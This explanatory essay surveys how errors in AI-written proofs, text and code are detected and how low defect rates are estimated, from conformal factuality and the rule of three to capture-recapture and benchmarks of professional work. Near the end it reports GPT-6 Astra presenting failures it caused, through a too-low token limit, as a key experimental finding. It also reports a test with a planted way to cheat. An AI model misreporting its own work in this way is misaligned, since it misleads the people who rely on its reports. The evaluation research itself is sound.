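*ProcessBench* (2024) established a standard test for checkers of mathematical reasoning. A model reads a solution step by step and must identify the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. The test stops at the first error because it is debatable whether a step that follows logically from a wrong one is correct.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 200 solutions that three AI models wrote to recent competition problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in these solutions. GPT-5, the best checker, found 78.7 percent of the wrong steps and wrongly flagged 5.7 percent of the correct ones.

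Those rates imply that 91 percent of GPT-5's flags were correct, but 42 percent of the steps in the test were wrong, partly because the graders also counted a step as wrong whenever it built on an earlier error. If only 1 percent of steps were wrong and GPT-5 had the same error rates, about 12 percent of its flags would be correct.

Weak checkers accepted nearly every step. Llama 3.3 70B found 10 percent of the wrong steps and accepted 98 percent of the correct ones. On ordinary output with 1 percent of steps wrong, its verdicts would be right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 94.2 percent for GPT-5. An evaluator who compared the two by overall accuracy would therefore choose Llama, even though it misses 90 percent of the wrong steps.

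Detecting that a solution is flawed is easier than locating the flaw. GPT-5 rejected 94 percent of the flawed solutions through its verdicts on individual steps, but when Pandit and colleagues asked it directly for the first wrong step, it answered correctly for 63 percent. Locating an error doesn't prove that the model understood it. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model identified the faulty step in a problem about handshakes but changed the answer to 22 instead of the correct 12. The paper therefore also requires a correction that leads to a valid solution.

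More reasoning helped GPT-5 and two smaller OpenAI models find wrong steps. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments made little difference for the smallest of the three.

#### Errors in research papers

Research proofs are longer, and their errors are harder to find. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 specific errors. Even after eight runs, a plain AI judge and their own method both missed roughly 40 percent of these errors. Both also flagged several other places per paper. Some of these may contain real errors that the authors never disclosed, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

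The method gives proofs the structure of formal proofs without using a formal language. A model rewrites the proof as separate units with explicit premises and conclusions, then checks each unit on its own. In one competition solution, an earlier result established that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The error was easier to find once the rewritten proof put the two statements side by side.

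A single run of this method with GPT-5.5 found 66 percent of the errors in 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed, and 77 percent of its reports were correct. A plain AI judge found 54 percent of the errors, and 76 percent of its reports were correct. But 13 of the 16 proofs were flawed, so these figures also come from a set with an unusually high share of flawed proofs.

Automatic checkers are particularly weak on unfamiliar mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that its checker could accept flawed proofs when they used a rigorous-looking format to present incorrect facts from a field unfamiliar to the model.

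### Unsupported passages

Checkers for ordinary text look for spans that the source doesn't support. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers from AI systems that use tools, scores these checkers in two ways. The easier score only requires a checker to detect that an answer contains at least one unsupported span. The harder one requires it to mark the span, and the mark counts only if the text marked by both the checker and the annotator is at least 75 percent of the text marked by either.

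Suppose the annotator marks "made a profit of $12 million" and the checker marks "$12 million". The overlap is two of six words, or 33 percent. The checker's mark then counts as a false alarm and the annotator's as a missed error, although the checker marked exactly the words that are wrong. *Enoki* (2026) reports that annotators often mark more than the incorrect words, so scores for locating errors can understate how useful a checker is.

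*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines existing datasets into a benchmark of 6,461 examples from six kinds of task. Checkers trained for one kind of text often did well on it but worse on others. General models that reasoned before answering were more consistent. Both had trouble finding subtle errors.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker on five kinds of medical summary, in which 4.4 to 8.5 percent of sentences were unsupported. This test is much closer to ordinary output than the mathematics tests are. The checker found 83 to 95 percent of the unsupported sentences and flagged 8 to 24 percent of all sentences. Those figures imply that 22 to 49 percent of the flagged sentences were unsupported, depending on the kind of summary. The checker wrongly flagged about 4 to 20 percent of the supported sentences.

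### Bugs in code

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9 percent of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7 percent.

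Claude Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, and 64.2 percent of those that people discovered only later. Together, its findings and the human reviews would have caught 82.1 percent. But the test can include only bugs that someone eventually found. If other bugs went unnoticed, the true detection rates for people and AI are probably lower.

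AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. They performed up to 25.5 percent worse on code from a large company, where spotting a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

Yang and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, because every change contained a known bug. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and those that didn't match the known bug could have been other real problems, trivial remarks or mistakes. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which earlier AI critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone.

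### Conformal factuality

None of these checkers tells a user how likely a whole document is to be free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed a method that does, by deleting doubtful claims until the rest is correct with a chosen probability. It adapts *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set a margin of safety. It has five steps:

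1. A model splits each output into claims, and a scoring method gives each claim a confidence score. One such method has GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
2. People label every claim in a set of example outputs as correct or incorrect.
3. For each example, the highest score of any incorrect claim becomes its cut-off. Deleting every claim with that score or lower would leave only correct claims. The cut-off is 0 if all the claims are correct.
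4. The user chooses an acceptable error probability *α* and puts the cut-offs of the *n* examples in order. The threshold is the cut-off in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), counting from the lowest and rounding the position up.
5. The system deletes every claim in a new output that scores at or below the threshold, and joins the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose a buyer has nine labelled memos and wants an 80 percent chance that everything left in a new memo is correct. The cut-offs of the nine memos, in order, are 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.88. Here *α* is 0.2, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the threshold is 0.70. The new memo contains these claims:

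| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company was founded in 1998 | 0.97 | Kept |
| It has 12 major customers | 0.81 | Kept |
| Its operating profit was $12 million | 0.66 | Deleted |
| A former supplier is suing it | 0.58 | Deleted |

The guarantee comes from ranking the cut-offs. If the new memo is the same sort as the nine labelled ones, its own cut-off is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. There is therefore an 8 in 10 chance that it is no higher than 0.70, in which case the filter removes every incorrect claim.

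For a 90 percent guarantee, the threshold would be 0.88 and only the founding date would remain. A 95 percent guarantee would need at least 19 labelled memos, because with nine the required position would be past the end of the list.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers. For short biographies, it raised the share of answers with no incorrect claims from about 25 percent to about 80 percent, but removed around half of the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised that share by about 15 percentage points and removed about 10 percent of the claims.

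#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires correct labels and assumes that joining the remaining claims doesn't change their meaning. It would hold even if the confidence scores were random, but the filter would then have to delete far more correct claims.

The labelled examples and the new outputs must also be *exchangeable*, like random draws from the same pool. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke this assumption in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* by setting the threshold with examples from GPT-4 and then using it on outputs from other models. The share of fully correct outputs could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. A company that switches to a new AI model would therefore need to label new examples. The share of fully correct outputs also fell sharply when they replaced some of the correct claims with plausible false ones. Including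 enough false claims in the labelled examples restored the guarantee but left more outputs empty.

Even when the assumptions hold, the probability is an average over all outputs. If half of the memos cover simple accounts and are always correct after filtering, while the other half cover complicated accounts and are correct 60 percent of the time, the filter meets its 80 percent target. But a buyer of a company with complicated accounts gets much less protection than the target suggests. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem when it set one threshold for questions about inventions and landmarks. The original method met its target overall but not within each topic, and an adaptive version came much closer to meeting it within each topic.

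#### What filtering removes

In the example, the filter deleted the incorrect profit figure and left only correct claims, but the buyer can no longer use the memo to value the company. The buyer will at least notice that the figure is missing. If the lawsuit is real, deleting the mention of it could itself be a fatal defect, because the buyer has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

A filter with a strict target can remove nearly everything. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested two older models on three sets of questions, some of which required evidence from several documents. With a 95 percent target, 95.8 to 97.2 percent of answers contained no unsupported claims, up from 55.6 to 76.0 percent without filtering. But the filter kept only 4 to 31 percent of the claims and left 49 to 90 percent of the answers empty.

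Empty answers count as fully supported, so the guarantee can mislead users about the answers they receive. In the worst case, only 9.7 percent of answers had any content left. Between 2.8 and 4.2 percent of all answers contained an unsupported claim. None of those were empty, so roughly 29 to 43 percent of the non-empty answers contained one, which is about as bad as the unfiltered answers. The test had only 60 questions per set, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a user still needs to know how often the non-empty answers are correct.

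Chen and colleagues propose measuring this directly, along with whether an output still contains enough correct information to answer the question. They also found that small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

Applying the guarantee to whole documents, without deleting parts of them, is even less practical. To meet a similar target by rejecting whole medical summaries, Bedi and colleagues had to reject 28 to 84 percent of them. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) at first counted an AI-written X-ray report as acceptable only if it matched the reference on every finding. Too few reports met this standard to set a useful threshold.

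#### Alternatives to deletion

CARE flags doubtful sentences and leaves them in the summary for a clinician to check. Its target was for at most 15 percent of documents to contain an unsupported sentence without a flag, and the actual share was between 5.7 and 12.8 percent. If a dose is wrong, a flag lets the clinician correct it, whereas deleting the sentence would leave the summary without a dose.

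CARE also looks for omissions by marking important sentences in the source that the summary seems to leave out. It found about 90 percent of the omissions, but for the three kinds of long document it had to mark 62 to 72 percent of the source. Its guarantee covers the average share of omissions found, and in 56 to 94 percent of the long documents it missed at least one omission.

In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews with or without these marks. The clinicians noticed 50 percent of the omissions without the marks. With the marks, either the clinician or CARE identified 79 percent, and the reviews took no longer. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60 percent with the marks, but that increase was not statistically significant, and the trial did not show that the final summaries were better.

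Other methods try to keep more of the content:

- *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) makes doubtful claims less specific, so "$12 million" might become "more than $5 million".
- *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to make sense together, which matters if a later step of an argument depends on a deleted one.
- *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) steers the model towards answers made up of high-confidence claims, and reports more useful results than deleting claims afterwards.

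### Shared blind spots

A second checker, like a second human reviewer, helps less if it misses the same defects as the first. If each finds 80 percent of defects and their misses are independent, 4 percent of defects get past both. That rises to 15 percent if the second misses three-quarters of what the first missed. A checking model can also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the output. For example, a model that treats an insurance payment as ordinary income when writing an output will probably do the same when checking one.

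Several studies have found that AI models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It found substantially higher agreement between models with the same developer or underlying design, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

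*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 1 means the errors rose and fell together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between people. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the human figures come from other research. A high correlation on such questions doesn't prove that the models would miss the same wrong figure in a memo.

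Using AI judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of grading model.

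How much weight to give agreement between checkers depends on whether they share errors. In the example with 10,000 claims, 21 percent of one checker's flags were correct. If a second, independent checker had the same error rates, 88 percent of the claims that both flagged would be defective. If it repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 30 percent would be. Looking for contradictions between answers doesn't fully solve the problem, because models that share a consistent mistake don't contradict each other (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

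#### Models that check their own work

A model can find many of its own errors when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), AI models reviewed their own programs with proven security flaws and recognized the flaw in 70 of 89 cases (79 percent). This suggests that many of the flaws came from not thinking about security while writing rather than from a lack of knowledge. But every program was flawed, so a model that called all code insecure would have scored 100 percent.

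In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so the gap may exist because those errors were harder to find, rather than because Gemini is worse at checking its own work.

The benefit of self-review also depends on how much checking the model has already done. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a second review by the same model helped GPT-5.5 but added little for Claude Opus 4.7. The paper suggests that Claude had already caught most of the errors it could find. Reviewers sometimes broke working programs, for example by tidying up code that handled a delicate special case.

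Shared errors can also undermine a conformal guarantee, because the guarantee depends on correct labels. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label most of their examples and the smaller GPT-5-mini to score the sentences. When they added labelling errors that matched the scoring model's mistakes, the share of hospital discharge summaries with an unflagged unsupported sentence rose to 27 percent, above the 15 percent target. Having clinicians label the examples would avoid this problem but take up their time.

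A different kind of checker may help more than another model. Rewriting the algebra project's paper in Lean exposed gaps that several AI reviews had all missed. A memo can't go through a proof checker, but the buyer could require a separate list of all one-off income and have a program subtract it from the profit. If the insurance payment is on that list, the check would catch the $2 million error even if every model involved thought the payment was ordinary income.

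## Estimating a low rate of fatal defects

Suppose the system that writes due-diligence memos improves enough that an investment fund wants to use its memos without review, as long as fewer than 1 percent have a fatal defect. Someone has to check enough memos to show that the rate is that low. Ten clean memos would be weak evidence, because a system that fails 10 percent of the time still produces ten clean memos in a row about a third of the time.

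### The rule of three

If a share *p* of memos are defective and defects in different memos are independent, *n* memos are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest defect rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 percent and take natural logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A system with a defect rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing a clean sample, so 3/*n* is a 95 percent upper bound. So 300 clean memos are enough to claim a defect rate below 1 percent, and 3,000 are enough to claim one below 0.1 percent. At 200 minutes per memo, checking 300 would take 1,000 hours and checking 3,000 would take 10,000.

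A system can meet the fund's target and still fail this test. If its true defect rate is 0.5 percent, a sample of 300 memos will contain at least one defect 78 percent of the time. One defect raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the evaluator would need 474 memos with no more than one defect to support "below 1 percent". The evaluator has to choose the sample size in advance, because the bound no longer has 95 percent confidence if they keep adding memos until it looks low enough.

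The rule also assumes that the reviewer notices every defect. If a reviewer who catches 70 percent of defects finds none in 300 memos, the result shows only that the rate is below about 1.4 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent would take about 430 memos with no defects found.

### Many results from few sources

Evaluators can collect 3,000 results cheaply by running an agent 30 times on each of 100 tasks. But because repeated runs of a task tend to succeed or fail together, the later runs add little information. If each task gets *m* runs and the correlation between runs of the same task is *ρ*, the *effective sample size* is about

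total runs / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 194 independent runs. If none of them fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 1.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Even 1,000 runs per task would raise the effective size only to 200, whereas one run on each of 3,000 different tasks would raise it to 3,000. The formula for effective size describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide when there are no failures.

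A similar problem arises when defects cluster within documents. Suppose a reviewer checks 75 memos of 40 claims each and finds nothing wrong. That result is still consistent with 4 percent of memos being defective. If each defective memo has five defective claims, 0.5 percent of all claims could be defective. Treating the 3,000 claims as independent would wrongly put the limit at 0.1 percent.

One remedy is to calculate the uncertainty from the number of independent sources. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used a model to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar. Its 65,704 pairs of items came from only 82 papers, so the study calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing 82 papers at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result from all the pairs from those papers.

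### When the grader makes mistakes

An automatic checker can examine far more memos than a person can, but its false alarms distort the observed defect rate. Suppose a checker flags 80 percent of defective memos and 2 percent of sound ones. In 10,000 memos, it would give these results on average:

| True defect rate | Defective memos flagged | Sound memos flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
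| 1% | 80 | 198 | 2.78% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 2.08% |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 2.00% |

A tenfold drop in the true rate, from 1 to 0.1 percent, lowers the observed rate by only 0.7 points.

If the evaluator knows the checker's error rates, they can correct for them. With a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the observed rate *q* equals *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

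With 278 flags, the corrected rate is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI graders.

The correction is very unstable when defects are rare, because it takes the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the checker flagged ten of the 500 sound memos used to estimate its false alarm rate. The 95 percent interval for that rate is about 1.1 to 3.6 percent, so the true defect rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.1 percent.

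More human labels reduce the corrected estimate's margin of error, but they can also make the checker unnecessary. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, with human labels on about 5,000 memos, the corrected estimate from the 10,000 checked memos would have a margin of error of about 0.7 points. If the evaluator instead counted the defects that people found in those 5,000 memos, the margin would be less than 0.3 points.

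Other methods make better use of the human verdicts by starting from the defect rate people found in a small sample and adjusting it if the checker flags a different share of the remaining outputs. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that an earlier comparison, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), found such methods more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction when each output either passes or fails.

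Fiedler also shows why an evaluator shouldn't apply a checker's error rates on one model's answers to another model's answers. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the gap between *d* and *f* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/(*d* − *f*)², so cutting the gap to a quarter multiplies the variance by about 16. In one comparison that applied the same error rates to both models, the corrected estimates ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence.

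Correcting for the checker's error rates cannot recover the defect rate when the checker flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's agent for taking food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 rounds of conversation, the agent's automatic gate passed every round, but human review confirmed 23 defects. With *q* at zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the error rates are.

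The rule of three would not have helped either, because it would have bounded how often the gate is triggered, not how often the agent goes wrong. In one set of 220 rounds, the AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the company had connected the gate only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so none of those notes could trigger it.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

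If two people review the same work separately, the overlap between their findings gives some idea of how much they both missed. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, trace its use in software inspection to a 1992 paper by Eick and colleagues, who treated the defects each inspector found as one catch.

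Zhang and colleagues had two people separately label 80 rounds of conversation with the ordering agent. One flagged 15 rounds as defective and the other flagged nine, with eight in common. The second person therefore found 8 of the first person's 15, or 53 percent. If they also found 53 percent of all defective rounds, the total is 9 / 0.53, or about 17. In general, if the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ defects and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

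*n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Together, the two people flagged 16 different rounds, so by this estimate there is about one more that neither flagged. A variant by Chapman, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, works better for small counts and gives almost the same answer here.

The estimate assumes that the defects one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. Shared blind spots violate this assumption and make the estimate too low. Suppose a batch of memos has 40 defects. Half are plain errors, which each reviewer finds 90 percent of the time, and half are subtle ones like the insurance payment, which each finds 10 percent of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 20 defects, and the other reviewer also finds about 16.4 of them. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which implies that the two reviewers together missed about one defect, when they actually missed about 16.

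AI checkers that make the same mistakes as each other would also produce false reassurance. More elaborate models account for some defects being harder to find than others, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists several such models among the most effective for software. But they need more reviewers, with a minimum of four for suitable estimates according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014). Even these models can't reveal a type of defect that every reviewer always misses.

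Other problems make the estimate too high. If one reviewer checks the figures and the other checks the legal claims, they will rarely find the same defects, even if they miss very few. False alarms also raise the estimate because they add to one reviewer's count but not to the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues measured this effect in the computer code of an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, where compiled files record which results depend on which others. Only 81.8 percent of the links found by a simple text search were real, so combining the search with the compiled record gave an estimate 1/0.818, or 1.22, times the true number.

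The method also needs a reasonable number of defects. If two reviewers find three and two defects, with one in common, the estimated total is six. If the first reviewer had also found both of the second reviewer's defects, the estimate would be three. An evaluator testing a very reliable system may therefore have to pool the findings from many memos.

### The worst of several answers

Another approach is to ask a system the same question several times and look at its worst answer. In 2025, OpenAI included such a test in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians. HealthBench's main score is an average, based on criteria the physicians wrote.

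*Worst-of-k* is the expected lowest score among *k* answers to the same question. To estimate it, the evaluator collects *n* answers, puts their scores in order from the lowest, *s*₁, to the highest, *s*ₙ, and averages the minimum over every possible group of *k*. Since *sᵢ* is the lowest score in C(*n* − *i*, *k* − 1) of the C(*n*, *k*) groups, the result is

Σ *sᵢ* × C(*n* − *i*, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*).

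If five answers score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, their average is 0.60, worst-of-2 is 0.47 and worst-of-5 is 0.20. The evaluator then averages the results over all questions. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, worst-of-*k* would equal pass^k.

TechRound, a news site, reports that when models answered the same HealthBench question 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 when HealthBench launched, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, so a drop of a third would leave it at about 0.40.

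Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, found larger drops for some models. They had six models answer each of 60 clinical cases ten times. By *k* = 10, MedGPT's score had fallen by about a third, and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B by two-thirds. DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for *k* up to 3 and about 0.4 at *k* = 10. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGPT, and DeepSeek-R1 also graded the answers.

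These drops don't measure how often an answer is dangerous. An answer can score badly because it leaves out several useful but inessential points. The lowest score also tends to come from the answer that the grader marked most harshly. Suppose every answer from a model deserves 0.60, but the grader's marks vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. Worst-of-16 would be about 0.42, so grading noise alone could produce a drop of almost a third. The evaluator could estimate how much of a drop comes from the model by grading the same answer 16 times and comparing the drop in those marks with the original drop.

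OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports only average HealthBench scores, which don't show whether the worst answers have improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, up from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 36.6 on a harder subset, up from 33.1. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinicians' uses, it scored 64.7, up from 60.5. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI adjusts these scores for length. The adjusted scores aren't directly comparable with o3's score. OpenAI also thinks the original HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides further progress.

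### From a small test to millions of uses

Even if 3,000 tested memos have no defects, the defect rate could still be nearly 0.1 percent, or almost 1,000 memos in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This gives more information than recording only whether each answer failed.

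Most prompts have a tiny elicitation probability, so the danger comes mainly from the few worst ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred typically has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes it will halve again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻² (1 percent), and the worst in 100,000 would have 10⁻¹ (10 percent). An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures.

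The method converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). It plots the ten highest scores in the test against the logarithm of their rarity, fits a straight line, and extends the line to the number of prompts expected in use. The method relies on a statistical result that, under fairly general conditions, the extremes of large samples follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line.

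Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024 and earlier, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts asked for dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

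These forecasts are useful for a warning but too imprecise for a guarantee. Their average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some were very far off. The line depends on only ten points, so one unusual prompt can change it considerably. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would require a forecast for a million times as many.

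The method would be harder to apply to fatal defects in memos. In most of the experiments, the unwanted behavior was one sentence or keyword, whose probability the researchers could calculate from the model without generating any answers. A wrong profit figure can take many forms, so an evaluator would have to generate many memos for each company and grade each one. A smaller experiment with repeated sampling gave promising results, but it detected failures by looking for a keyword. If a checker wrongly flagged 2 percent of sound memos, these false alarms would hide any elicitation probability far below 2 percent.

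### When an estimate stops applying

A bound or forecast applies only to outputs like the ones in the test. If the mix of tasks changes, the defect rate can change even if the system stays the same. For example, if complicated jobs grew from a fifth to half of the building firm's quotes, the share of quotes with a fatal defect would rise from 3 to 6 percent.

A change of users can have the same effect. Doctors testing a health chatbot might describe each case completely, while patients might leave out the medicines they take. Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same source, but warn that attackers may adapt to the model and people may start using it in new settings.

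OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra extremely difficult hacking challenges and planted a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. The model never tried it. OpenAI warns that the lack of attempts doesn't establish that the model would stay within limits elsewhere, because the test covered only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

A new model version can have a different defect rate and different kinds of defect, even if the product name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, kept the July version under the same name. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a length-adjusted score of 41.2 on the harder HealthBench subset, eight points above OpenAI's figure. The model version, its settings or the grader could explain the gap, so an evaluator who reports a defect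 rate needs to record all three.

Small monthly samples make it hard to keep an estimate up to date. If the fund can examine 50 memos a month, it needs six months to collect the 300 memos without a fatal defect that support a rate below 1 percent. If the developer replaces the model in the fourth month, the earlier memos don't count towards a bound for the new version, and the fund has to start again.

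## Why averaged benchmarks misstate readiness

An investment fund deciding whether to use AI-written memos seldom has 300 checked memos, so it usually starts with benchmark scores. These can give very different impressions. In February 2026, the best score was 74 percent on one benchmark of professional work and 4 percent on another, although experts compared the AI output with a professional's on both.

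### Three tests of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or writing a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare an AI system's output with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of its comparisons and tied 14 percent, for a total of 74 percent.

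A second professional of equal skill would win as often as they lost. With the same share of ties, they would win 43 percent of comparisons and win or tie 57 percent. By this measure, GPT-5.2 Pro did better than the professionals.

GDPval measures which output experts prefer, so an output can win and still be unusable, as with preference votes on images. The score also doesn't show how serious the losses are, because an output that loses for its dull layout counts the same as one that loses because it would bankrupt the client.

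*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reasonable client would accept AI work on 240 freelance projects, such as product animations, building designs and audio editing. The projects took professionals an average of 29 hours. Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's version and decide by majority whether the client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026, the rate had reached 16.1 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, and the others $50. US export controls interrupted the test, so Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the projects, but it would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed the rest.

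Few of the failures in the original study look like a single local defect in otherwise good work. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46 percent of the deliverables, missing or incomplete parts in 36 percent, corrupted or unusable files in 18 percent, and inconsistencies in 15 percent. Some had several of these problems. In one type of failure, the video was eight seconds long when the client had asked for eight minutes.

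The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt without human help.

The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because they would have rejected the work or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. When asked for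 a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information. A colleague would notice the cluttered graphic immediately, but would have to examine the experiment's settings to discover that the finding was wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. But Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that when Epoch AI tested them and four other models in November, none met its standard for an employee.

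AI can still do some of Epoch AI's work. Before publishing the October results, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that job. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps a test informative, but it also makes the score underestimate how much of the organization's work AI can do.

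### Where the gap comes from

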